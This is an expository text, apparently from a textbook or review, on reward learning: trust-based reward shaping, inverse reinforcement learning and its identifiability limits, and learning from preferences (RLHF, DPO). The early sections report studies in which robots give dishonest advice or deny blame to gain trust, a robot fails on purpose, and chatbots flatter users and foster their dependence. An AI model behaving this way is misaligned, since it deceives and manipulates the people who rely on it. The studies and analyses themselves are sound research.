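The bonus had no guaranteed limit on how much task performance it might sacrifice. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) provides one by using potential-based shaping. The potential, Φ, is proportional to α, the robot's record of successes. As usual with such shaping, the total extra reward depends only on the starting and final states.

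The final potential isn't fixed at zero here, so it can influence the robot's choices. The designer picks a limit, ε, and scales Φ so that its discounted value differs by at most ε between any two final states. The robot therefore can't gain by giving up more than ε points of task reward for trust.

They tested this on a similar search mission, again with simulated people who used reverse psychology. At the first site, the robot estimated the danger at only 6%, so the honest advice was to leave the gear off. With ε = 0, it gave the opposite advice whenever trust was below a threshold. With ε = 30, it was honest in more situations, and with ε = 300, in most of them. The loss of task reward stayed within the limit each time.

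At ε = 300, the calculated total value was higher when the robot started with low trust. Guo and colleagues suggest this is because the robot then has more trust reward to earn. The shaping total also subtracts Φ for the starting state, which lowers it for a robot that starts with a good record. This makes the total reward a poor way to compare robots that start with different records, though it doesn't affect what the robot does.

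Both simulations assume that trust rises only when the robot's advice turns out to be right. Rewarding trust is then nearly the same as rewarding accuracy, which is why it made the robot honest. The method may work differently with people whose trust can rise for other reasons.

### Trust the machine hasn't earned

A robot can protect people's trust by blaming something else for its failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) estimates how trust changes after a failure, depending on how the robot responds. High trust stayed high with probability 0.88 if the robot denied responsibility and 0.83 if it gave a detailed explanation. The gap is small, but a robot rewarded for keeping trust high would choose denial. Once trust was low, denial didn't help, but an explanation had a 10% chance of restoring it.

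Flattery also increases trust. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. A 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues reported two of the experiments, with 1,604 people.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from an online forum, whose users had judged the person describing the conflict to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat the participant's actions either as justified and morally acceptable or as unjustified and unacceptable.

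Participants rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 7. Performance trust covers qualities such as capability and dependability, and moral trust covers qualities such as truthfulness and integrity. In the live chats, performance trust was 0.43 points (8%) higher for the flattering chatbot, and moral trust was 0.45 points (9%) higher. They also rated its answers as better and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But they were more convinced that they had been right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

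In the imagined conflicts, people gave higher trust ratings to the reply that contradicted the forum's judgement. If the forum was right, calibrated trust would have produced the opposite result. The live chats had no independent verdict, so they can't be used to determine which chatbot gave better advice. There was also no neutral chatbot for comparison, so some of the difference may be because people dislike being condemned. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

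Trust ratings were also a poor guide to how much a machine influenced people. In one experiment, some participants were told that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system, although AI had written all of them. Participants trusted the replies less when they were labelled as AI, but flattery changed their judgement of the conflict just as much whichever label they saw. A designer therefore can't assume that people who report low trust will resist a machine's advice.

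These experiments show what training a chatbot on trust ratings could reinforce, although none of them trained one that way. Cheng and colleagues warn that optimising for users' immediate satisfaction has probably already made chatbots more flattering.

### Rewarding calibration

A reward for calibrated trust would have to compare what people do with what the machine can do in the same situation. Suppose a shuttle would cope with 80 of 100 situations and fail in the other 20. Three operators supervise it:

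| Operator | Lets it drive when it would cope | Lets it drive when it would fail | Overall reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Ben | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 100% |
| Cara | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% | 60% |

A reward for trust would favour Ann's behaviour, although she never prevents a failure. Guo and colleagues (2023) also mention, but didn't test, steering trust towards a target level. With a target of 80%, the shuttle's actual success rate, Ben and Cara would score equally well, even though Cara makes the most mistakes. Ben ranks as the best supervisor only in the last column.

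That column is hard to fill in on the road, because when an operator takes over, nobody sees what the shuttle would have done. It is easier to fill in for questions with known answers. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) simulates a rule that chooses between a worker's answer and an AI system's, based on the worker's confidence and the AI's performance on the question. When workers disagreed with the stronger AI, the rule chose the AI's answer about 92% of the time, while the workers chose it 70% of the time. The rule was also more accurate, which suggests that the workers trusted this AI too little. The benefit of more trust depended on how capable the AI was, so the result doesn't justify rewarding reliance in general. For advice about a personal conflict, there may be no agreed answer to check against.

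Calibration also can't replace the task reward. A shuttle that always fails would get a perfect calibration score if its operator always took over. Unless the score covers each kind of task separately, a robot that is good at some tasks and bad at others could still benefit from failing on purpose, as Chen and colleagues' simulated robot did.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends designing robots so that people's expectations match what the robots can do, rather than to maximise trust. It favours evidence from people's behaviour rather than their attitudes, collected over repeated use. It also proposes structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before using it unsupervised. In such a session, people could watch the table-clearing robot try to lift an unbreakable glass, so they would learn to take the real one themselves without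 losing confidence in the robot with bottles.

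## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and what can be proved about it

A driver balances speed, comfort and safety without writing down how much weight she gives each. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover those weights from her driving. Many different rewards could explain the same behaviour, so every algorithm needs a rule for choosing between them.

### Rewards that make the driver optimal

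Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem formally in 2000, assumed that the driver acts optimally. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, and let V(s) be the return she gets by following her policy from state s. For every state s and every other action a, the reward must then satisfy

Σ P(s′ | s, her action) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where P is the probability of each next state s′, and the sums run over all next states. This means that no other action would have given her a better expected future. Because her policy is fixed, V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. Each condition is therefore a linear inequality, and standard software can solve a large number of them together.

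A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies these conditions, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell therefore look for the reward under which the driver's actions are better than the next-best ones by the widest margin, while limiting how large the rewards can be.

Suppose the shuttle's driver chooses ride B (8 units of progress and 2 of jerk) over ride A (10 and 6) and staying parked (0 and 0). Ride B scores at least as high as ride A if w₁, the weight on progress, is at most twice w₂, the weight on the jerk penalty. It scores at least as high as staying parked if w₂ is at most four times w₁. Weights of 1 and 1 meet both conditions, but so do 1 and 3, and 0 and 0. If each weight must lie between −1 and 1, ride B's largest possible lead over the better alternative is 2.8 points, when w₁ is 0.6 and w₂ is 1.

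Having the widest margin doesn't make a set of weights more likely to be the true one. If the true weights are both 1, a new ride with 11 units of progress and 4 of jerk has a return of 7, higher than ride B's 6. But under the learned weights, the new ride scores 2.6 and ride B scores 2.8, so the shuttle would choose ride B.

### Matching the driver's features

Abbeel and Ng showed in 2004 that an agent can do about as well as the driver without finding her true weights. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return of a policy is the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals. Two policies with equal totals therefore have equal returns, whatever the weights are, and policies with close totals have close returns. For example, a shuttle that averages 7.9 units of progress and 2.1 of jerk differs from ride B by 0.1 on each feature, so its return is within 0.2 of the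 driver's if neither weight is larger than 1 in magnitude.

Their algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, trains a policy that is optimal for those weights, and adds it to the policies already found. It repeats these steps until the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance. Some mixture of these policies then has a return within that tolerance of the driver's. The number of rounds depends on the number of features, not on the number of states.

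This guarantee covers only how the return compares with the driver's. The weights in the final round may still be far from the true ones, and the guarantee fails if the features leave out something that matters. Matching averages can also produce behaviour quite unlike the driver's. For example, a driver who makes 5 units of progress with 3 of jerk every morning has the same averages as a shuttle that takes ride A half the time and stays parked the other half.

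### Allowing for mistakes

Real drivers are inconsistent. If the driver takes ride B on Monday and ride A on Tuesday, both choices can be optimal only if the two rides have equal reward. Later methods therefore assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, which means she is more likely to choose a better ride but not certain to.

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method (2007) applies Bayes' rule to each recorded action and produces a probability distribution over rewards. If two candidate rewards predict the same behaviour, their relative probabilities never change, which shows that the data don't distinguish them. The method needs a lot of computation because calculating an action's likelihood under a candidate reward requires solving a planning problem for that candidate. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that practitioners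 prefer methods that find a single best reward because they scale better to large problems.

The best known of these is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008. Many probability distributions over rides have the same average features as the driver's rides. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out and so assumes the least beyond the averages. When actions have predictable effects, this distribution follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. Fitting the weights then means making the demonstrated rides as probable as possible. The direction in which to change the weights has a simple form:

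gradient = demonstrated features − features expected under the current weights

Suppose the driver demonstrates ride B, the only alternative is ride A, and the current weights are 1 for progress and 0.2 for jerk. Ride A has a return of 8.8 and ride B a return of 7.6, so the model gives ride B a probability of only 0.23. The expected features are the averages over the two rides with these probabilities:

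| | Progress | Jerk |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated (ride B) | 8 | 2 |
| Expected | 9.54 | 5.07 |
| Difference | −1.54 | −3.07 |

The driver made less progress than the model predicted, so the weight on progress falls. She also caused less jerk than predicted, and because the reward subtracts jerk, the weight on jerk rises. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on progress becomes 1 − 0.154 = 0.85 and the weight on jerk becomes 0.2 + 0.307 = 0.51. Ride B now has a slightly higher return than ride A, and its probability is 0.58.

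If the driver always takes ride B, further steps keep raising its probability without ever reaching 1. The weight on progress eventually turns negative, because these data show only that she gave up progress for a smoother ride. Designers can prevent this by penalising large weights or by including more alternatives, such as staying parked. If instead she takes ride B on 88% of mornings, the steps stop when the model's probability is also 88%. Starting from weights of 1 on progress and 0.2 on smoothness, the weights settle at about 0.68 and 0.84. Weights of 1 and 1 give the same probability, so even an endless record of choices between these two rides couldn't determine both weights.

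A real town has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the end of the journey. It gives each state a "soft" value, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of its actions' values. These values determine how likely the model driver is to take each action. The algorithm then works forwards from the start to calculate how often she would visit each state, and adds up the features along the way. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles environments in which actions have random effects.

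Maximum-entropy drivers can behave differently from drivers who apply the Boltzmann formula to one action at a time. Suppose one turning leads to a single road worth 5 points, and another leads to ten roads worth 4 points each. With β = 1, a driver who applies the formula to the two turnings, valuing each by its best road, chooses the first 73% of the time. A maximum-entropy driver chooses the second 79% of the time, because the probabilities of its ten roads add up to more than the probability of the single better road.

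Adversarial methods extend the idea to problems where even this calculation is too large. They train a discriminator to tell the driver's actions from the agent's, while training the agent to act so that the discriminator can't. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, the discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the driver as exp(f)/(exp(f) + π), where π is the agent's own probability of taking that action. The function f serves as the learned reward. Hong and colleagues note that such methods are designed to learn rewards that withstand changes in the environment, but that they make assumptions about the driver similar to those of the maximum entropy method.

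### What unlimited demonstrations leave open

Some ambiguity about the reward would remain even if the learner knew exactly how the driver behaves in every state. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much ambiguity remains under three models of the driver: optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy.

If the driver is optimal, multiplying her reward by any positive number does not change her behavior. If she is Boltzmann-rational, the learner can determine the scale of her reward only if it knows β. Potential-based shaping cannot be detected from her behavior under any of the three models, because it adds the same amount to the reward of every ride from a given starting point.

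Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on where an action leads, which creates a further ambiguity. Suppose that braking on a wet road causes a skid 10% of the time. A reward of −10 for a skid and 0 for a clean stop averages −1, and so does a reward of +8 for a skid and −2 for a clean stop. The driver behaves the same way on wet roads under either reward, although the second favours skidding.

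Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and this redistribution between outcomes are the only ambiguities in the reward when the driver is Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy with known parameters. Neither changes how the reward ranks policies in the environment where the driver gave her demonstrations, so the ambiguity is harmless if the agent will work in that environment with the same discount factor.

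An optimal driver reveals less, because her behaviour shows which policies are best but usually not how the rest compare. If she always completes her trips, the learner can't tell whether she would rather crash halfway or stay parked, which is the comparison that most of the driving rewards in the audit by Knox and colleagues got wrong. In principle, a Boltzmann-rational driver reveals this preference, because she sometimes makes worse choices, and the worse a choice is, the less often she makes it. But if a completed trip scores 100, staying parked scores 0 and β is 1, she stays parked less than once in 10⁴³ trips.

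In practice, the recordings contain no direct evidence about many states. A driver who always avoids a flooded street shows only that the penalty for driving through it is large enough to justify the detour, so penalties of 10 points and 1,000 points may explain her route equally well.

### When the environment changes

Suppose the shuttle learned its reward on wet roads and then has to drive on ice, where braking causes a skid half the time. A reward of −10 for a skid and 0 for a clean stop averages −5 on ice, which discourages braking. A reward of +8 for a skid and −2 for a clean stop averages +3, which encourages it. The wet-road demonstrations were equally consistent with both rewards.

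A change in the discount factor can have a similar effect. Skalse and Abate give an example in which an agent can go straight to its destination or stop on the way. Suppose we add 90 points for reaching the stop and subtract 100 points for leaving it one step later. For a driver with a discount factor of 0.9, the change is worth 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so she behaves as before. An agent with a discount factor of 0.89 gains 90 − 89 = 1 point by stopping. If both numbers were 1,000 times larger, it would gain 1,000 points, which could outweigh everything else in the reward.

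To quantify how bad this can get, Skalse and Abate need a measure of the distance between two rewards. Simply comparing their numerical values would be misleading. Doubling a reward changes its values but doesn't change any decision, and a tiny reward is numerically close to its negative even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. Their measure, a STARC metric, first removes differences due to shaping, redistribution and scale. The version they mainly use is 0 when two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

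They prove that if the discount factor changes at all, or the effects of even one action change, two rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well can be a distance of 1 apart, so a small change doesn't guarantee a small error. This is a worst-case result over all possible rewards, and it doesn't show that a typical learned reward fails when the road gets slightly more slippery.

Demonstrations from several environments narrow down which rewards fit. If a learner knows that braking causes a skid 10% of the time on wet roads and 50% of the time on ice, and that braking is worth −1 on average on wet roads and −5 on ice, only a reward of −10 for a skid and 0 for a clean stop fits both averages. This works if the learner has the right model of the driver.

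### When nobody knows how rational the driver is

Suppose the driver regularly brakes late before a bend. She may not mind jolts, or she may dislike them but not be paying attention. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study what a machine can infer if it has to learn both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. They represent how she pursues it as a planner, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skills and biases. The machine observes only the policy.

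Each of these explanations fits everything the driver does:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| No goal | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and follows a fixed set of habits |
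| Sensible | A penalty for jerk, and points for progress | Plans well but sometimes notices bends too late |

More recordings, even from new roads, can't distinguish between the four, because they all predict the same action in every situation. Any reward can fit the recordings if the planner is free to vary. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without further assumptions, for any policy the machine follows, some possible reward makes its regret at least half the maximum possible.

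Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. For the simplest explanation, that program describes a planner and a reward that together fit the driver's behaviour. A short addition to the program runs the planner on the reward and produces her policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the first three explanations in the table, for example by giving 1 point to whatever action the policy takes. Those three explanations are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one.

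The same reasoning applies to the sensible explanation and its opposite. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, so do the reward with its sign reversed and a planner that reverses the sign again before using it. The two extra minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so a machine can't use simplicity to determine whether the driver likes or dislikes jolts.

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because in a contrived one the sensible explanation could be a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the first three, because it has to specify which of the driver's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Part of their evidence is that people disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, and sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument.

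### Would modest assumptions be enough?

People judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a machine with a few such assumptions could infer the rest from enough data.

We can test this hope on the late-braking driver. If the machine assumes that she achieves her aims better than someone acting at random, it can rule out the anti-rational explanation and the one with no goal. If it also assumes that her reward depends only on progress and jerk, with the same weights everywhere, it can rule out a reward for doing whatever she does. But it still can't distinguish a low weight on jerk from a high weight combined with poor attention. To do that, it needs information about her attention, such as which bends she saw in time, and a recording of steering and braking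 doesn't contain that.

Researchers have had mixed results with such assumptions. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a learner can sometimes infer the reward better from an irrational demonstrator than from an optimal one, if it knows what kind of irrationality the demonstrator has. This is possible because an irrational person's mistakes also depend on what she wants.

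Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly how wrong a model of the demonstrator can be before the learned reward becomes unreliable. The weaker of their two standards requires the learned reward to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Learner's model of the driver | Errors it tolerates under the weaker standard | Errors it tolerates under the stronger standard |
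|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, provided she takes the best actions most often in every state and every action at least occasionally | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but without a simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |
| Optimal | None | None |

The result for the Boltzmann model under the weaker standard supports the hope that modest assumptions are enough. The learner doesn't need to know how often the driver makes each mistake, as long as the best action is always her most common one. The late-braking driver fails this condition because she usually brakes too late before a bend, so the shuttle would learn that braking late is best.

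The difference between the two standards matters when the best action isn't available. Suppose three routes are worth 10, 9 and 0 points, and the driver takes them 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, choosing the third out of habit. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model correctly infers that the first route is best, but it also infers that the third is better than the second. If roadworks close the first route, the shuttle takes the third and gets 0 points instead of 9.

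### Small errors in the model

None of the three models is robust to errors in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that, however small the error, the distance between the learned reward and the true one can be at least 0.5 under the STARC metric, about the same as between unrelated rewards. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate had expected a small error to do little harm, but their analysis could only classify rewards as equivalent or not.

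The reason is the ambiguity described above. Two rewards can produce the same behaviour under the driver's own discount factor but rank policies in nearly opposite orders under another. The learner returns the same reward in either case, and that reward can't be close to both. Discount factors are hard to know, since estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

Such an error can distort the learned reward even in a less extreme case. Suppose a driver with a discount factor of 0.9 chooses 6 points now over 10 points five steps later, because the later reward is worth only 5.9 to her now. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and an optimal driver infers that the later reward is at most 6.3 points, because it attributes her choice to a smaller reward instead of to her impatience.

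Skalse and Abate also consider a model that is slightly wrong about how likely each action is. No continuous model of the driver, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, guarantees a small error in the learned reward in this case either. In the simplest example, one driver slightly prefers smooth rides and another slightly prefers fast ones. Both choose almost at random, so a tiny error in the model can make the learner confuse them, although their rewards are a distance of 1 apart. A driver with such weak preferences would lose little if the shuttle got them backwards, but the metric doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the size of the rewards.

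These worst cases also allow the true reward to be almost anything. A reward that depends only on progress and jerk can't include an arbitrary bonus for reaching a stop and an arbitrary penalty for leaving it. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward is still allowed. For example, if the reward is known to come from a single transition, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. They also note that analysing likely rewards could give more favourable results than their worst-case analysis.

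### When better models give better rewards

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also begin with a worst case. They prove that when actions are continuous, a model of a person can be arbitrarily close to the truth in every state and still lead to a squared error in the reward's parameters that is more than half of the largest possible.

Their proof uses a hypothetical person with a quirk chosen to match the recorded actions. Suppose the data show a driver pressing the brake to exactly 63.7% of its range, and drivers who don't mind jerk very strongly prefer this exact position, but not 63.6% or 63.8%. The preferred range is so narrow that it hardly affects their overall behaviour, so the ordinary model of a driver is nearly right about them. But anyone who knew about the quirk would take the recording as strong evidence that the driver doesn't mind jerk, while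 someone using the ordinary model could conclude the opposite. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the actions in the data.

Their favourable result rules out such quirks by assuming that the probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in the reward's parameters. This means that the logarithm of each probability, as a function of the parameters, curves downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. It follows that

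expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the model's action probabilities are from the person's, and is zero if they match. It is averaged over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so a more accurate model of people gives a tighter guarantee.

Suppose the shuttle's designer fixes the weight on progress at 1 and knows that the weight on jerk lies between 0 and 1. Its true value is 1. The model assumes β = 1, so it predicts that the driver will choose ride B over ride A 88% of the time. She is less consistent than that and chooses B 80% of the time, as a Boltzmann-rational driver with β of about 0.69 would. The divergence is 0.027 and c is about 1.23, so the theorem bounds the error in the weight on jerk at 0.21. With unlimited data, the method learns a weight of 0.85, an error of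 0.15. The wrong β causes this error because the weight on progress is fixed. It would do no harm if both weights could shrink together.

If both weights are unknown, the assumption fails for these two rides. Adding 2 to the weight on progress and 1 to the weight on jerk leaves the driver's choice probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities have no curvature in that direction. In general, strong log-concavity can't hold if two different rewards produce the same behaviour. The theorem is therefore consistent with the negative results of Skalse and Abate, which depend on such pairs of rewards. Hong and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by explicitly assuming that the data determine a single best reward.

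Skalse and Abate argue that this assumption is unrealistic in most cases. They also object that Hong and colleagues measure error by the distance between parameters, which can be small even when two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

The theorem also gives bounds for particular biases, but these can be very loose. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 per step, and discount factors of 0.98 for the person and 0.99 for the model, the bound allows a divergence as large as 500. The divergence in the shuttle example was 0.027. The bound shrinks to zero as the two discount factors approach each other.

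Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than these bounds. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1 point, and the learner had to infer the value of the goal. Moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, the error in the inferred value grew gradually as the person's behaviour moved away from the learner's model of them. The error also grew gradually in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged the engine's power or hadn't finished learning to fly.

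They then collected landings from 10 people, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways because they misjudged gravity. They trained a behavioural clone on the pooled landings and treated it as the true human policy. They tested a series of models between a near-optimal pilot and this clone. The closer the model was to the clone, the more accurately the learner located the pad, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the position.

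In all these experiments, the learner had to infer only one number, which leaves little room for the ambiguities that cause the negative results. The models in the human experiment also moved directly towards the clone, by mixing in more and more of its behaviour. A researcher who instead adds one known bias to a model of real drivers may correct one error but leave another that the first had partly cancelled out. Still, the experiments show that a moderately wrong model can be good enough when the unknown part of the reward is small and the learner knows the rest of the task.

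## Learning a reward from pairwise preferences, and what can be proved about it

Pairwise preferences can cover any behaviour that someone can record or simulate, including behaviour that no sensible person would demonstrate. For example, a driver who always completes her trips never shows whether she would rather crash halfway or stay parked, but a researcher can show her both outcomes and ask which is better.

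### From answers to a reward

The Bradley-Terry model is the choice formula for two options. If the learned reward gives the two segments returns R₁ and R₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

The formula leaves out β because changing the scale of the learned reward has the same effect. If the two segments have returns of 3 and 1, the difference is 2 and the model predicts an 88% probability that the first is preferred.

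Training compares such predictions with people's answers. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. A tie counts as half an answer for each segment:

| Answer | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Second is better | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| Tie | – | 1.13 |

Training adjusts the reward to lower the total loss over all comparisons. In this example, the answer "second is better" pushes the two returns about seven times as hard as the expected answer. If people choose the first segment 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when the model also predicts 70%, which requires the first segment's return to be 0.85 higher than the second's. If they always choose the first, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so designers have to limit the size of the rewards, as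 they do with demonstrations.

The person judges a whole segment, but the model has to give a reward to every step. It can do so because the same kinds of step appear in many segments. If the person repeatedly prefers segments without a jolt to otherwise similar segments with one, the model can reduce the training loss by giving jolts a low reward.

### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

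Modern work on preferences largely starts from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from preferences in much simpler problems, often with features chosen by hand. The 2017 method uses neural networks for both the reward and the policy, and repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program cuts short segments from the resulting trajectories.
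2. A person watches two segments as video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, declares a tie or says they can't tell. The program discards the "can't tell" answers.
3. Three reward models learn from the answers, each using a different random sample of them. The average of their normalised predictions is the learned reward.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to increase the total learned reward.
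5. The program draws ten times as many new pairs as it needs and asks about those on which the three models disagree most.

These steps run at the same time, so the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. The researchers also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. If a careless click picks the wrong option in a pair whose returns differ by 10, this assumption lowers the loss from 10 to about 3, so the click distorts the reward less.

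The researchers tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, hiding the true reward from the agent. With 700 human answers per robot task, the agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results in the games, with 5,500 human answers per game, were more mixed. When a program answered according to the true score, the agent came close to ordinary reinforcement learning in BeamRider and Pong but never matched it in Breakout or Space Invaders. Human answers usually worked as well as the program's or slightly worse. With human feedback, the agent failed to finish the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm trained on the true score, because people rewarded progress towards passing a car as well as the pass itself.

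Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and people judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

These tests show that comparisons can communicate a goal, but not that they can uncover one, because the contractors worked from written instructions that closely followed the hidden reward. For example, the instructions for one robot said that moving to the right came first and height was the tiebreaker. Each result with human feedback also comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers answered the questions for two of the robot tasks.

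The backflip is closer to the method's intended use because there was no reward function to hide. The researchers answered 900 questions in less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes these answers as 900 bits of feedback. From them, a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip repeatedly and land upright each time. The researchers also taught another robot to move forward on one leg and a car in the game Enduro to keep level with the traffic.

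They then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. Asking about single moments instead of clips made each answer much less useful. In some tasks, choosing pairs by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing them at random. They also tried collecting all the answers at the start of training. In Pong, the reward model then learned only part of the game from the early clips, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it kept the same rally going indefinitely.

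### Language models

The same procedure can train a chatbot. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train a language model on good examples. The model then writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose the better one. The reward model starts as a copy of this language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, and developers train it on people's choices using the cross-entropy loss. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is one action, so each segment is a single step.

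Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to maximise

average learned reward − κ × KL divergence from the original model

Here the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the chatbot's answer probabilities are from the original model's, and κ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that difference. The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/κ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 3 and 1, their probabilities become 88% and 12% with κ = 1, or 73% and 27% with κ = 2.

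Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this relationship in reverse. If a policy is the best one for some reward, the reward of each answer must equal κ × log(new probability / original probability), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The extra term cancels out when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. Developers can therefore put the chatbot's probabilities into the cross-entropy loss and train the chatbot directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Suppose κ is 1 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another. The implied difference in reward is log 2 − log ½ = 1.39, so the chatbot predicts that 80% of people prefer the first. In tests with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the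 usual method at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short dialogues. DPO still assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and still learns only from the answers that people compared.

### What comparisons can and cannot determine

Suppose the shuttle's true reward is −1 for each step until it arrives, with another −1 for a jolt. A smooth three-step segment has a return of −3, and one with a single jolt has −4. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the returns become 3 and 2. The difference is still 1, so the model still predicts 73% of answers will favour the smooth segment. The addition raises the returns of any two segments of equal length by the same amount, so even unlimited answers about such segments can't distinguish the two rewards.

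But the two rewards call for opposite behaviour. The table compares three smooth rides in a simulation that stops after 100 steps:

| Ride | Return at −1 per step | Return at +1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives after 3 steps | −3 | 3 |
| Arrives after 5 steps | −5 | 5 |
| Never arrives | −100 | 100 |

The true reward favours the quickest ride, but under the shifted reward the best policy is never to arrive. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem and reports experiments in small grid worlds where the agent could end the task early. Without a remedy, the standard model performed very badly there, whether it learned from real or simulated preferences.

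Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes last equally long, because every return rises or falls by the same amount. Christiano and colleagues kept episodes the same length by removing the signals that end them early, such as a robot falling over. The constant also makes no difference for a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best policy then stays the same even if each prompt has a different constant.

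*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests a remedy for tasks that can end early, which is to extend each ride past its end with steps that have a fixed reward of 0. If the shuttle arrives after three steps, a five-step segment then includes two steps of standing at the destination. Its true return is −3, compared with −5 for a segment in which the shuttle drives for all five steps. Under the shifted reward, the returns are 3 and 5, so the two rewards now predict opposite answers.

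Other kinds of comparison reveal more. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove what a learner could infer from unlimited answers to every possible question of a given kind:

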